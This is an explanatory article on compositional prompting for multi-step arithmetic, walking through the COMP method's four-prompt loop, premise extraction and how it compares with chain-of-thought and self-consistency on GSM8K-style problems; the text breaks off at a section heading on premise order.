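# Compositional prompting for multi-step arithmetic: setting a subgoal, computing it and checking whether the question is answered

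## Chain-of-thought prompting and the subgoal-by-subgoal alternative

Compositional prompting gets a large language model to solve one problem through several separate requests, each for one part of the solution. The main example for school arithmetic is COMP, which *GSM-PLUS* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo. COMP is a reaction to an older and simpler technique, chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning steps and then the answer in a single response.

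### Prompts, worked examples and the next word

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. It adds one token, then repeats the process with the longer text. The prompt is the text that the user supplies for the model to continue, and it does not change the model itself. In practice, as *To CoT or Not to CoT* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes, a prompt wraps a question in an instruction, the model generates a response, and a short piece of code extracts the answer from it.

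A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction and the question. A few-shot prompt first gives some worked examples, each a question with its answer, and then asks the real question in the same format. The GSM8K prompt in *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) still uses this format. It has two worked examples, one about a girl who has 5 apples and buys 3 more, the other about a box of 12 pencils that loses 4. A 2026 model can already do this arithmetic, so the examples must serve some other purpose. Jiao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models*, offer a mathematical account of that purpose. They treat every document as the product of a hidden task, so a model reading a prompt is in effect inferring which task it belongs to, and each worked example shifts the inference towards the intended one.

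The response also depends on how the next token is picked from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt gives the same response every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can give different responses. A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less likely tokens. A temperature of 0 amounts to greedy decoding, and at 0.7, a common choice, less likely tokens have a real chance of being picked. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used 0 when a model had one guess at a problem and 0.7 when it had a hundred, since a hundred identical guesses are no more useful than one.

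### Janet's ducks

The same paper introduced GSM8K, the benchmark behind most of the results that follow. It has about 8,500 human-written grade-school word problems, 1,319 of them test questions. Each takes two to eight steps of adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Cobbe and colleagues thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all, and estimated that fewer than 2% contain an error that breaks the problem.

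One of the test questions concerns a woman named Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She has three at breakfast, puts four into muffins for her friends and sells whatever remains for $2 an egg. The question is how many dollars she takes in daily. A model answering directly has to go from the text to "18" at once. With chain-of-thought it writes something like this first:

16 − 3 − 4 = 9 eggs left to sell.
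9 × 2 = 18 dollars a day.

The number 9 appears nowhere in the question. Once the model has written it down, it is part of the model's input, and the second line needs only one multiplication. Chain-of-thought prompting works mostly in this way. Without the written 9, the model has to do both operations internally before the first token of its answer.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique using eight handwritten examples, each with a few sentences of working between the question and the answer. The researchers did no further training and used greedy decoding. On GSM8K, the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of GPT-3 rose from 15.6% to 46.9%. On word problems with a single operation, PaLM scored 94.1% either way. Small models often got worse.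 An 8-billion-parameter version of Google's LaMDA fell from 3.2% to 1.6%, and the paper describes the chains from small models as fluent but illogical.

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that chain-of-thought prompting can improve accuracy without worked examples. Adding "Let's think step by step" after the question raised the accuracy of a version of GPT-3 on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%, though eight worked examples with chains still did better, at 48.7%. This early follow-up to chain-of-thought prompting already split each solution across two requests. The first produced the reasoning, and the second fed that reasoning back and asked for the final number.

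It is less clear why chain-of-thought prompting works. Wei and colleagues tested some simple explanations on a LaMDA model with 137 billion parameters, which scored 6.5% without a chain and 14.3% with one. Prompting for the equation alone scored 5.4%, so the benefit did not seem to come just from producing the equation. Prompting for a row of dots as long as the equation scored 6.4%, so extra tokens, and the extra computation they allow, did not seem to be enough either. Placing the chain after the answer scored 6.1%, though it should have helped there too if it only brought relevant knowledge to the surface. Of these variants, only reasoning in words before the answer improved the score.

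Theorists disagree about why chain-of-thought helps. One view, which Jiao and colleagues trace to a 2023 proof by Feng and others, is that a transformer (the type of network behind these models) has a fixed depth and cannot solve certain problems unless it writes down intermediate results. Jiao and colleagues think this leaves out the model's uncertainty about which path to take. In their account, the chain splits a hard problem into smaller ones that the model already mastered in training. The two accounts seem compatible, and Janet's problem fits either. In experiments, Sprague and colleagues separated planning (turning a problem into a series of operations) from execution (carrying them out) and found that chain-of-thought helps mainly with execution. A model that planned and then handed the plan to an external solver did better than a model that did both.

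Models can now do much more arithmetic without writing out steps, but there is still a limit. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve more than 90% of three-digit multiplications with no written steps, while even frontier models cannot solve five-digit ones this way. The arithmetic in the problem about Janet's eggs is well within the range they can handle.

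### What the chain leaves unstated

The two-line solution is correct, but it uses the numbers 16, 3, 4 and 2 without first recording that these are the relevant facts. This does no harm in the original question, where every number is relevant. Li and colleagues also wrote a version in which Janet feeds two eggs to a parrot and a neighbour gives her two to replace them. The answer is still 18, but a model that subtracts the parrot's eggs without adding the neighbour's gets 14. A problem altered like this to test whether the model still solves it is called a perturbed problem, and the original is its seed question. GSM-Plus, the benchmark released with COMP, consists of perturbed problems made from GSM8K.

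A chain of thought also doesn't have to state what each line is for. Wei and colleagues give an example in which Jill teaches 35 hours a week at $20 an hour and coaches 15 hours a week at $30, for 50 weeks. To find her coaching hours for the year, the model should have calculated 50 × 15. Instead it multiplied her weekly hours by her hourly pay, 15 × 30, treated the resulting 450 as hours, and gave her annual pay as $36,500 instead of $57,500. If the model had first set the subgoal of finding "coaching hours in a year", the 30 would have been easier to spot as the wrong number, though the model could still have missed it.

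The third gap is the stopping point. Another model answer in the same paper is to a problem in which Kelian has to read two recipes, one with 20 instructions and the other with twice as many. The model correctly worked out that the second recipe has 40 instructions, then gave 40 as the answer. Almost every line in that chain is true, but the model stopped before adding the first recipe's 20 instructions.

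Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chains from the large LaMDA model. In 22% of them the only fault was one missing step, as with Kelian. Another 16% had correct reasoning except for a wrong number, as with Jill, and 8% had only an arithmetic slip. The other 54% needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the question. An early error can also spread through a single response, since every later line builds on it. Cobbe and colleagues observed that the models of 2021 had no mechanism for correcting themselves midway, and that a solution that went off course soon became unrecoverable.

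Compositional prompting uses a separate prompt for each of these unstated decisions. COMP first has the model list the premises, the facts in the problem that the solution may need. It then asks for a subgoal (the next quantity to find), the calculation, and whether the question has been answered. If it hasn't, COMP repeats these three steps. Li and colleagues tried this because the models they tested often skipped steps or made mistakes in the middle of a solution. To reduce skipping, they borrowed repeated decomposition from work on questions that require linking several facts, and to reduce mistakes, they borrowed the practice of having a model comment on its own output at every round.

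The LaMDA errors suggest that COMP would help with some failures more than others. It seems most likely to help with errors like the one in the Kelian problem, because it checks whether 40 answers the question. It may help less when a model misunderstands the problem, since the model can misread it as easily in four requests as in one, although a list of premises might expose the misreading. COMP also separates planning from execution, as Sprague and colleagues did in their experiments, but it leaves both to the language model, whereas their best results came from giving execution to a solver. These are guesses from an error count on a weaker model, and GPT-3.5-Turbo may not fail in the same proportions.

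### Voting, the other use for extra calls

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) proposed another way to use extra model calls besides compositional prompting. The method, self-consistency, samples several independent chains of thought for the same question and returns the most frequent final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. Wang and colleagues illustrated it with the duck problem. Two of three sampled chains reach 18 in different words and the third reaches a wrong answer, so the method returns 18.

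Voting over sampled chains assumes that correct chains agree with each other more often than incorrect ones do, because there are many ways to be wrong. Sampling 40 chains per question raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% with one greedy chain to 74.4%, a large gain at the time. Voting cannot help when the model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, and it needs answers that can be compared exactly, such as numbers rather than essays.

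Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole response, adjusted for length. This scored 74.1%, no better than plain counting. The model gave similar probabilities to its right and wrong solutions, and the researchers concluded that it could not tell them apart well. This is a reason for some doubt about COMP and any other method that relies on a model to check its own work, although asking a model outright whether a step is correct is a different test from reading off its probabilities.

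COMP should also be compared with self-consistency at the same amount of computation. Sprague and colleagues point out that chain-of-thought uses more computation than a direct answer, and that a fair comparison would give both methods the same amount. Likewise, beating a single chain of thought with many COMP calls is a modest achievement if voting with the same number of calls would have done as well.

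### "Compositional", and the age of the evidence

The word "compositional" also often describes a kind of test that chains problems together, so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. For example, Janet's $18 a day might become the budget in a question about feed. Such a test measures whether a model can carry a result forward, and it can be run with any prompt. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) uses the related phrase "compositional reasoning" for an ability that models show to varying degrees. Compositional prompting is a procedure for prompting a model, so a paper with "compositional" in its title may be unrelated to it.

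The experiments of 2022 to 2024 used models far weaker than those of 2026. PaLM and GPT-3 could not solve most of GSM8K without a chain of thought. In tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 73.62% on GSM8K and GPT-4 scored 93.25%, which left little room for any prompting method to improve GPT-4's score on the original questions. These scores are still useful for comparing methods on the same model, but they are a poor guide to how much a method would help a current one.

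Part of the reason is that chain-of-thought has moved from the prompt into training. Sprague and colleagues noted in 2024 that ChatGPT and Meta's Llama 3.1 wrote out their steps by default for reasoning problems. Developers now also train reasoning models to produce a long chain of reasoning before answering. *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) treats these as a separate class from conventional models, tuned to use extra computation when answering. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the gains in capability since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning, and less to what a model can do in a single pass. A user who sends Janet's problem to a reasoning model gets a chain of thought without asking for one.

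## Running the whole loop on one problem

A reasoning model sets subgoals, checks its work and stops within one response. COMP splits that work into separate calls to GPT-3.5-Turbo, using an ordinary program that fills in a template, sends it, reads the reply and chooses the next template. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each prompt must contain everything the model needs, including its own earlier replies.

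Li and colleagues describe the procedure briefly in the body of their paper, using four prompts, and print the prompts in full in the appendix. The appendix has six templates because two of the prompts have one version for the first step and another for later steps. The two accounts also differ on what the third prompt does. The appendix is the better guide because it contains the wording the model received.

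### Four prompts and a loop

A step is one pass through the loop, made up of a subgoal and its calculation. Li and colleagues call this a "thought".

1. With Prompt 1, the model rewrites the problem as a numbered list of premises. This happens once per problem.
2. With Prompt 2, the model names the next subgoal and goes on to draft the calculation for it.
3. With Prompt 3, the model reviews the draft. If it strongly believes that the step contains an error, it explains the error and writes the step again. Otherwise it replies "Pass".
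4. With Prompt 4, the model compares the last subgoal with the target of the question. If they match, it replies "So the answer is" followed by a value, and the program stops. If they don't, it replies "No" with a reason, and the program goes back to Prompt 2.

In pseudocode, where `ask` sends a prompt to the model and returns the reply:

```
premises = ask(PROMPT_1, problem)
target   = last_sentence(problem)
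steps    = []

loop:
    draft  = ask(PROMPT_2, problem, premises, steps)
    review = ask(PROMPT_3, problem, premises, steps, draft)

    if review is "Pass":
        step = draft
    else:
        step = the regenerated step in review
    add step to steps

    reply = ask(PROMPT_4, problem, premises, steps,
                step.subgoal, target)
    if reply contains "So the answer is":
        return the value that follows
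```

The `else` branch is partly guesswork, because Li and colleagues instruct the model to regenerate a faulty step but do not describe how their program replaces the old version. Replacing the whole step, including its subgoal, seems the natural reading.

### What goes into each call

| Call | What the model receives | What the model returns |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | One worked example, the problem | Numbered premises |
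| Prompt 2 | Standing instructions, the problem, the premises, all earlier steps (or, for the first step, a worked example) | A subgoal and a draft calculation |
| Prompt 3 | Standing instructions, the problem, the premises, all earlier steps, the new subgoal and its draft | "Pass", or an explanation and a new version of the step |
| Prompt 4 | The problem, the premises, all steps including the new one, the last subgoal, the target | "So the answer is" and a value, or "No" and a reason |

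In the worked example in Prompt 1, James buys 10 CDs at $15 each with 40% off and sells five of them for 40. The question is how much money he was out. The example answer splits this into four numbered premises, and the fourth is the question itself. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) had used a nearly identical example, in which Alice buys five apples at $2 each with 50% off and sells two of them for 1. Li and colleagues do not cite that paper.

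Ling and colleagues had the model begin each step with the numbers of the premises and earlier steps it relied on. COMP also has a numbered list, but its steps don't include these references, so its program can't identify which premises a step depends on and sends the model all of them every time.

Prompts 2 and 3 begin with the same instructions. The model should take the simplest route at each step, handle the numbers carefully and do one calculation at a time. It should use every key fact and recognise irrelevant information. If the problem has no valid answer, it should finish with "So the answer is None".

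The instructions about key facts and distractions can conflict. In the version of Janet's problem with the parrot, the two eggs given to the parrot and the two from the neighbour look like key facts because they have numbers attached, but they are also distractions because they cancel out. The model can include both pairs in the calculation or ignore both, and either works. It will get the wrong answer if it includes one pair and ignores the other. The prompts don't specify which facts are key and which are distractions.

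The loop needs the instruction about "None" because some perturbed problems lack a fact that the solution requires. One version of Janet's problem, for example, leaves out how many eggs the ducks lay. No subgoal that the model can compute will match the target of such a problem, so without "None" the model has no honest way to end the loop. Prompt 4 allows only a value or a "No", so the model has to answer "None" to Prompt 2 or 3 and then repeat it as if it were a value at the completion check.

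The program takes the last sentence of the problem as the target, without any help from the model. This works well for most school problems, which tend to end with the question. But one GSM8K problem that Li and colleagues reprint gives Duncan's age and asks for Adam's in its last sentence, so the target would include a premise. That is probably harmless. A problem that put its question first and a fact last would be worse, since the program would then compare every subgoal with the fact.

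When the model answers "No" to Prompt 4, it also has to explain why, but the loop doesn't pass that explanation on to Prompt 2. The template for Prompt 2 includes only the subgoals and calculations from earlier rounds. The explanation would often describe what is still missing, which seems like the most useful information for choosing the next subgoal. The list of premises stays fixed throughout the loop. In Li and colleagues' published code, one script extracts the premises and saves them to a file, and another reads that file and runs the loop. If the list omits a fact, the loop never adds it, although the model can still find it in the full text of the problem, which is included in every call.

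### The "compute" call is a review

With the full prompts, the model starts calculating in response to Prompt 2, whereas the short account has it calculate with Prompt 3. The first line of Prompt 2 is an instruction to solve the question step by step, and the worked example for the first step goes straight from the subgoal (the price of a CD after the discount) to the working and the result, $9. The model likewise names a subgoal and continues into the arithmetic, which Li and colleagues keep as a "reference" for the next call.

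Prompt 3 returns the draft to the model with an instruction to review each item carefully. If the model replies "Pass", the number recorded is the one from its reply to Prompt 2. So the model usually does the arithmetic in response to Prompt 2 and only checks it in response to Prompt 3. Planning and execution are therefore less separate than the description of four separate jobs suggests. To separate them, the program could cut the reply to Prompt 2 after the subgoal and have the model do the arithmetic from scratch in the next call.

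The version of Prompt 2 for later steps is even looser, with no worked example and no instruction to stop after one step. The model receives an unfinished solution and an instruction to solve the question step by step, which is close to a chain-of-thought prompt that starts halfway through. Presumably the program keeps the first new step of the reply and discards the rest. If so, COMP differs less from chain-of-thought than it appears to. The model still writes most of the solution in the ordinary way, and COMP adds the list of premises, the review after each step and the explicit question about whether to stop.

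The review follows the same pattern as *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a model writes a first version, comments on it, and rewrites it based on the comments. *Self-Refine* applied this to tasks ranging from dialogue to mathematics. COMP combines the comment and the rewrite in a single call and applies them to one step at a time instead of a finished answer. It tells the model to rewrite a step only if it has "a strong belief" that the step contains errors. That wording presumably protects correct steps from needless rewriting but also lets more wrong ones through.

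COMP's review may not catch many errors, because it gives the model all the premises rather than only those that each step needs. Ling and colleagues had the same model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, judge single steps from GSM8K solutions, where half of the steps were wrong. It was right 84% of the time when it saw only the premises that the step needed, but 60% when it saw all of them.

### Anne's sweets in five steps

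Li and colleagues print a full solution to a problem in which Anne buys a box of 15 packs of sweets, with 60 pieces in each pack. She keeps two packs, gives one to her brother and divides the rest equally among her 10 friends. Each friend later gives 10 pieces back. The question is how many pieces each friend ends up with. Anne shares out 12 packs, or 720 pieces, so each friend gets 72 and is left with 62.

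The researchers made this problem by adding statements to a seed question so that the solution needs more operations, a type of perturbation they call "adding operation". The seed question doesn't mention a brother or anyone giving anything back, and its answer is 78. Chain-of-thought prompting, least-to-most prompting (in which the model breaks the problem into subquestions and then answers them in order) and COMP all solved the seed question.

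The printed solution starts at the first step, without the list of premises. Judging by the example about James, the list would have looked something like this:

Anne buys a box of 15 packs, with 60 pieces in each pack. She keeps two packs, gives one to her brother and divides the remaining packs equally among 10 friends. Each friend gives back 10 pieces. How many pieces does each friend end up with?

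The loop then ran five times.

| Step | Subgoal that the model stated | Calculation that it wrote | Where the result went |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pieces of sweets in the box | 15 × 60 = 900 | Nowhere |
| 2 | Packs that Anne kept or gave to her brother | 2 + 1 = 3 | Step 3, to get the 12 remaining packs |
| 3 | Packs that Anne had left | 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2 packs for each friend | Step 4 |
| 4 | Pieces that each friend received | 1.2 × 60 = 72 | Step 5 |
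| 5 | Pieces that each friend had after returning some | 72 − 10 = 62 | The answer |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the model got 50. It also started by calculating that the box holds 900 pieces, that Anne kept 120 and that her brother got 60, but it never used these numbers. It correctly found that 12 packs remained and that each friend would get 1.2 packs. It then rounded this down to one pack, on the grounds that a fraction of a pack is impossible, and subtracted the 10 returned pieces from the pack's 60. Li and colleagues classify the error as a missing step, the conversion of 1.2 packs into 72 pieces. It could equally be a misunderstanding, since the rounding seems to rest on the assumption that Anne couldn't open a pack.

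With least-to-most prompting, the answer was 50 as well. The model wrote six subquestions that form a sensible plan. The fourth was how many pieces each friend received, and the model answered 1.2 packs, which is correct but in the wrong unit. By the sixth, it no longer used this result and instead subtracted 10 from 60, the number of pieces in one pack.

### Reading the solution line by line

COMP's answer is right, but its first step is wasted. The model could have used the resulting 900 by subtracting the 180 pieces that Anne and her brother kept, but it switched to counting packs in the second step and never returned to that calculation. The standing instruction to take the simplest route did not prevent this. The review could not have been expected to catch it, because the step contains no error and neither Prompt 3 nor Prompt 4 includes a question about whether a step is needed. The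 900 stayed in the record, so the model received it again in every later call.

In the third step, the model calculated something other than its subgoal, which was the number of packs Anne had left (15 − 3 = 12). It wrote 12 without showing the subtraction, then divided by the number of friends, so the recorded result for "packs left" was 1.2 packs per friend. The arithmetic is correct and the number is useful, but a careful reader would send the step back. The review either left the step as it was or, if the model regenerated it, produced this version. We can't tell which happened from the printed solution, because it contains only the accepted steps and not the replies to Prompts 3 and 4.

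This slip may even have helped. In the least-to-most solution, the subquestion about pieces per friend required dividing by 10 and then multiplying by 60, and the model stopped after the division. In the COMP solution, the model overshot its third subgoal and did the division a step early, so the fourth step needed only the multiplication. If it had stopped at 12 packs, as the subgoal required, it would have had to do both operations in the fourth step. It might well have managed them, but the solution doesn't clearly show that setting subgoals saved the answer, because the model didn't keep to the decisive one.

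In the printed solution, the calculation for the fifth step only notes that each friend returned 10 pieces. The subtraction 72 − 10 = 62 comes after the words "So the answer is", which belong to the reply to Prompt 4, the completion check. If the printed text follows the calls exactly, the model did this final subtraction during that check, and no review covered it. Alternatively, the researchers may have shortened the solution for print, or the model may have used the phrase too early.

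Li and colleagues chose this example to COMP's advantage. In both of the comparisons they print, COMP is the only method to solve the perturbed problem. Across all 120 "adding operation" problems, COMP solved 63 and chain-of-thought solved 61. The example illustrates how the loop runs, but it doesn't show that COMP usually reaches the right answer where chain-of-thought rounds down to one pack.

### Completion is not correctness

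After each step, the model uses Prompt 4 to judge whether the goal of that step meets the target of the question, by comparing two phrases. For Anne's problem, most of these comparisons were easy. For example, "Pieces of sweets in the box" is clearly not what each friend ends up with. The comparison after the fourth step was harder. The model had found the number of pieces each friend received, but the question was about the number each friend had after returning some. The wordings are close and 72 is a plausible answer, but a "Yes" would have ended the loop too early. The model evidently replied "No", since there was a fifth step. It got the same kind of decision wrong in the problem about Kelian's recipes.

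However, the comparison does not check the value. Suppose the model had added the 10 pieces in the fifth step instead of subtracting them, and got 82. The subgoal would still have been the number of pieces each friend had after returning some, so it would still have matched the target, and the correct reply to Prompt 4 would still have been "So the answer is", followed by 82. The model could catch the mistake here, since the whole solution is in its context, but the prompt's wording does not direct it to check. A final answer from COMP therefore means that the model classified its last subgoal as the target quantity. Whether the value is correct depends on the earlier reviews, each of which covered a single step.

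No prompt in COMP has the model review the solution as a whole. Every review could be sound and the plan still wrong, for example if the model forgot about the brother in the second step and every later step followed correctly from 13 packs. The model could notice the omission in any later call, because each call includes the premises, but Prompt 3 directs its attention to the newest step and Prompt 4 to the newest subgoal.

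### Sixteen calls

A problem that takes *n* steps needs 1 + 3*n* calls, with one for the premises and three for each step (the subgoal with its draft, the review and the completion check). Regenerating a step adds no calls, because the model writes the new version in its reply to the review. Anne's problem took five steps and so 16 calls, while chain-of-thought prompting took one. Janet's original problem, which needs two steps, would take seven. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, so they would need 7 to 25 calls if each pass through the loop handled one operation.

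The wasted first step in Anne's problem used three of the 16 calls. In general, the length of the loop depends on how the model divides up the problem, and each unnecessary step takes three calls in COMP but only a line or two in a chain of thought. Later calls also have longer prompts, because the record of steps keeps growing. The calls for one problem must run one after another, since each depends on the reply to the one before, whereas the program can request all the sampled chains for self-consistency at once.

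Ten of the 16 calls were checks. Most of their replies were very short, "Pass" or "No" with a reason, but for each check the model had to read the whole problem, the premises and the solution so far. A program could skip some of these calls. For example, it could omit the completion check after the first step, because every GSM8K problem takes at least two steps. In Anne's problem, that would have removed one call and changed nothing else.

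More seriously, neither the prompts nor the paper's description of the method limits the number of steps. If the model keeps replying "No", the program keeps asking for another subgoal. The prompts also don't forbid the model to repeat a subgoal it has already computed. Li and colleagues use greedy decoding for both goals and calculations in the example command for their code, so there is no randomness to help the model stop repeating itself, although the prompt still changes as the record grows with each step. The subgoal-by-subgoal prompts in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) forbid the model to repeat a subgoal, with the explanation that "we don't want any infinite loops", and have it suggest alternatives alongside its first choice.

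Such an instruction lowers the risk but can't rule it out, because the model may reword an old subgoal and treat it as new. A cap on steps in the program is more dependable. A cap of ten would leave some room above the eight steps that the longest GSM8K problems need, and would limit the run to 31 calls. The program would also need a rule for what to return when it reaches the cap, since COMP as published produces an answer only when the completion check succeeds. The simplest rule would be to fall back on a single chain of thought.

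## Extracting the premises

COMP extracts a list of premises in its first call and includes that list, unrevised, in every later call, so every step relies on the model's first reading of the problem.

### What belongs on the list

A useful list contains every quantity with its unit, the relations between the quantities, and the question. *Focused Chain-of-Thought* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. An apple costs $2, a pear costs one and a half times as much, and Eve wants to buy fruit to eat more healthily. The question is what two apples and two pears cost. The list includes the price of an apple, the price of a pear as 1.5 times that, and the question, but omits Eve's reason for buying fruit. It doesn't give the pear's price as $3 because the extraction prompt forbids calculation. This rule is sensible, since a wrong product on the list would look like a given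 fact in every later call.

Extracting the question takes as much care as extracting the facts. Struppek and colleagues found rare cases in which the list omitted an instruction to give the answer as a percentage, so the model answered 0.05 instead of 5%.

COMP's extraction prompt is much sparser. It has the worked example about James's CDs, the new problem, and the opening words of the model's reply, "First, let us rewrite the question with labels." Li and colleagues describe this call as extracting the essential premises, particularly the numerical ones, but the prompt doesn't instruct the model to leave anything out. The instruction to recognise irrelevant information comes only in Prompts 2 and 3, when the list is already final. The worked example has no distracting number either, so it can't show the model how to handle one.

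### What condensing does to James's CDs

The worked example turns the five sentences of the problem about James into four premises, and two of these already interpret the original.

The second premise, "Each CD cost $15, and he gets them for 40% off", combines a price and a discount that the problem gives in separate sentences. Combining them is already a small part of the plan, and the first worked step, 15 × 0.60 = 9, follows almost directly from the merged premise.

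The third premise is "He sells 5 of them for 40". It leaves out the reason given in the problem, that James doesn't like these five. The omission is harmless, but it required a judgment that the reason was irrelevant. The 40 still has no unit, and it could be the price of one CD or of all five. At $40 each, James would have received $200 for CDs from an order that cost him $90, so he wouldn't be out any money. The question of how much he was out only makes sense if he got $40 for all five, which leaves him $50 out. "He sells 5 CDs for $40 in total" would be a better premise, but a model could write it only after reasoning about the question.

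Janet's problem has a similar gap. She bakes muffins every day "with four", and whoever writes the list has to add "eggs". Condensing the problem makes the facts easier to find, but it requires some interpretation that no later call checks. Keeping the original wording would avoid this, but the list would then be little more than the problem with its sentences numbered.

### Testing extraction as a separate call

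Struppek and colleagues ran the most direct test of extraction as a separate step. In their method, F-CoT, one call extracts numbered facts and the question, and another call solves the problem from that list alone. COMP sends the original text along with the list. Struppek and colleagues compared F-CoT with "think step by step" prompting on Qwen3 reasoning models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

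F-CoT mostly saved tokens. On SVAMP, a set of easy word problems, the models generated about a third as many tokens as before. They generated about half as many on GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in GSM8K with unusual ones, and on MATH-500, which has harder mathematics. Accuracy was about the same except in the smallest model. However, Struppek and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts was right, which can hide small differences. They also tried two prompts that have the model list the conditions at the start of its ordinary response, and neither noticeably changed accuracy or length. The saving therefore seems to come from solving the problem without its original wording, so COMP would save less.

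They then varied the list itself, using the 14-billion-parameter model on MATH-500:

| What the solving call received | Tokens | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in numbered tags and the question | Baseline | 98.6% |
| The same facts as a plain numbered list | No difference | No difference |
| The same facts as an unnumbered list | 12.6% more | No difference |
| The tagged list and the original question | 19% more | 99.4% |

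Numbering made the solution shorter, but the exact format hardly mattered. Adding the original question let the model recover anything the list had omitted or made unclear, and it still used about 41% fewer tokens than without a list. This supports COMP's choice to send both the list and the question. The baseline already solved 98.6% of problems, so accuracy had almost no room to improve, and the table is better evidence about token use than about correctness.

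Some models also extract premises poorly. When the 0.6-billion-parameter model listed the premises and the 14-billion-parameter model solved the problems, only 41.2% of the answers were correct. Extractors larger than 14 billion parameters brought no further gain. Since the list is short, Struppek and colleagues suggest having a large model write it and a small one do the longer work of solving.

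Telling a model to use only the listed facts can have the side effect of making it accept an apparent typo, as one of Struppek and colleagues' examples shows. In the GSM-Hard version of Janet's problem, her ducks lay 16 eggs and she uses 4,933,828 of them for muffins. Given the original text, the 14-billion-parameter model treated the number as a typo, replaced it with 4.933828 and answered $16.13. Given the list and told to use only the facts in it, the model also questioned the number but answered −$9,867,630, which is what the benchmark expects. Struppek and colleagues count this as a benefit and note that a more careful prompt might achieve it without a list. It is a benefit on a benchmark, but a person who had really made a typo would be better served by a model that questioned the number.

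### A fact lost, or a fact too many

Extraction can fail by omitting a fact that the solution needs. Li and colleagues give a problem about a raspberry bush with six clusters of 20 fruit and 67 more scattered over it. A bird eats 15 and a squirrel takes three clusters. GPT-3.5-Turbo, using chain-of-thought prompting, computed 120 − 15 − 60 = 45 and never added the 67, which would have given the correct answer of 112. Listing the premises first would probably have put the 67 on its own line, where it is harder to overlook. If the list had omitted it, however, the listed facts would still have led to 45.

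The opposite failure is to list an irrelevant fact and then use it. In another of their problems, Jack has $100 and Sophia gives him a fifth of her $100. She also bought a book for $30. MAmmoTH-13B, a model trained to solve problems by writing short programs, began its program by storing every number as a variable, including the price of the book. These variables were in effect its list of premises. It then computed 100 − 1/5 − 30 = 69.8, but the correct answer is $120.

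A stricter extraction prompt filters out more distractors but also loses more needed facts. Sending the original problem along with the extracted list can help the model recover those facts, but it also reintroduces the distractors.

### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023), Shi, Chen and colleagues measured how much one irrelevant sentence lowers accuracy. They chose 100 GSM8K training problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve, and added an irrelevant sentence to each. For example, they added a sentence about the age of Claire's father 20 years ago to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. The added sentence could be on or off topic, mention a person connected to the characters or a stranger, and contain a number similar in size to the others or very different. The combinations gave 58,052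 problems, the GSM-IC benchmark, from which the researchers sampled 4,000.

They tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model in the GPT-3 family. With chain-of-thought prompting, it solved 95% of the original 100 problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. They also counted how many problems it solved in every altered version, which is a much harder standard.

| Method | Altered problems solved | Originals solved in every version |
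|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 72.4% | 6% |
| With an instruction to ignore irrelevant information | 77.8% | 15% |
| With a distractor in the worked example | 76.8% | 14% |
| With a vote over 20 samples | 88.1% | 30% |
| Least-to-most | 77.5% | 18% |
| Least-to-most with a vote over 20 samples | 93.4% | 45% |

Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" recovered about a quarter of the lost accuracy. A general instruction to solve grade-school math problems did not help much, so the gain came from the wording about irrelevance. COMP's instruction to recognise distractions is similar, and I would guess that it gives a gain of about the same size. Voting helped far more. Among 20 chain-of-thought samples, at least one was right for 99.7% of the altered problems, so the model could nearly always ignore the irrelevant sentence but did not do so reliably.

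Distractors lowered accuracy most when they resembled real premises. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model solved 63.1% of the problems with an on-topic distractor and 80.7% of those with an off-topic one. This is a problem for extraction, because the most harmful distractors are also the hardest to filter out.

A distractor can also lead to a wrong answer without entering the calculation. In one problem, Maria's $8 bar of soap lasts two months, and the question is what a year's supply costs. The distractor is a sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. With least-to-most prompting, the model generated a subquestion about what Maria spends on soap every 10 months and answered $960 instead of $48. With chain-of-thought prompting, it never used the 10 but ignored the fact that a bar lasts two months and answered $96.

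Later models have the same weakness to varying degrees. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used synthetic problems to control the distractors precisely, and found that irrelevant context disturbed both the choice of reasoning path and the arithmetic. *DAGGER* (2026) tested distractors in Bengali word problems, where chain-of-thought accuracy fell by up to 40.7 points. Reasoning models lost less, 14 to 20 points, but used about five times as many tokens as standard models. Facts about a related person or object were again the most disruptive. The strongest models may be much less fragile. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026), which mainly concerns the formatting of competition problems, found frontier models largely resilient, while open-weight reasoning models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

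### The order of the premises

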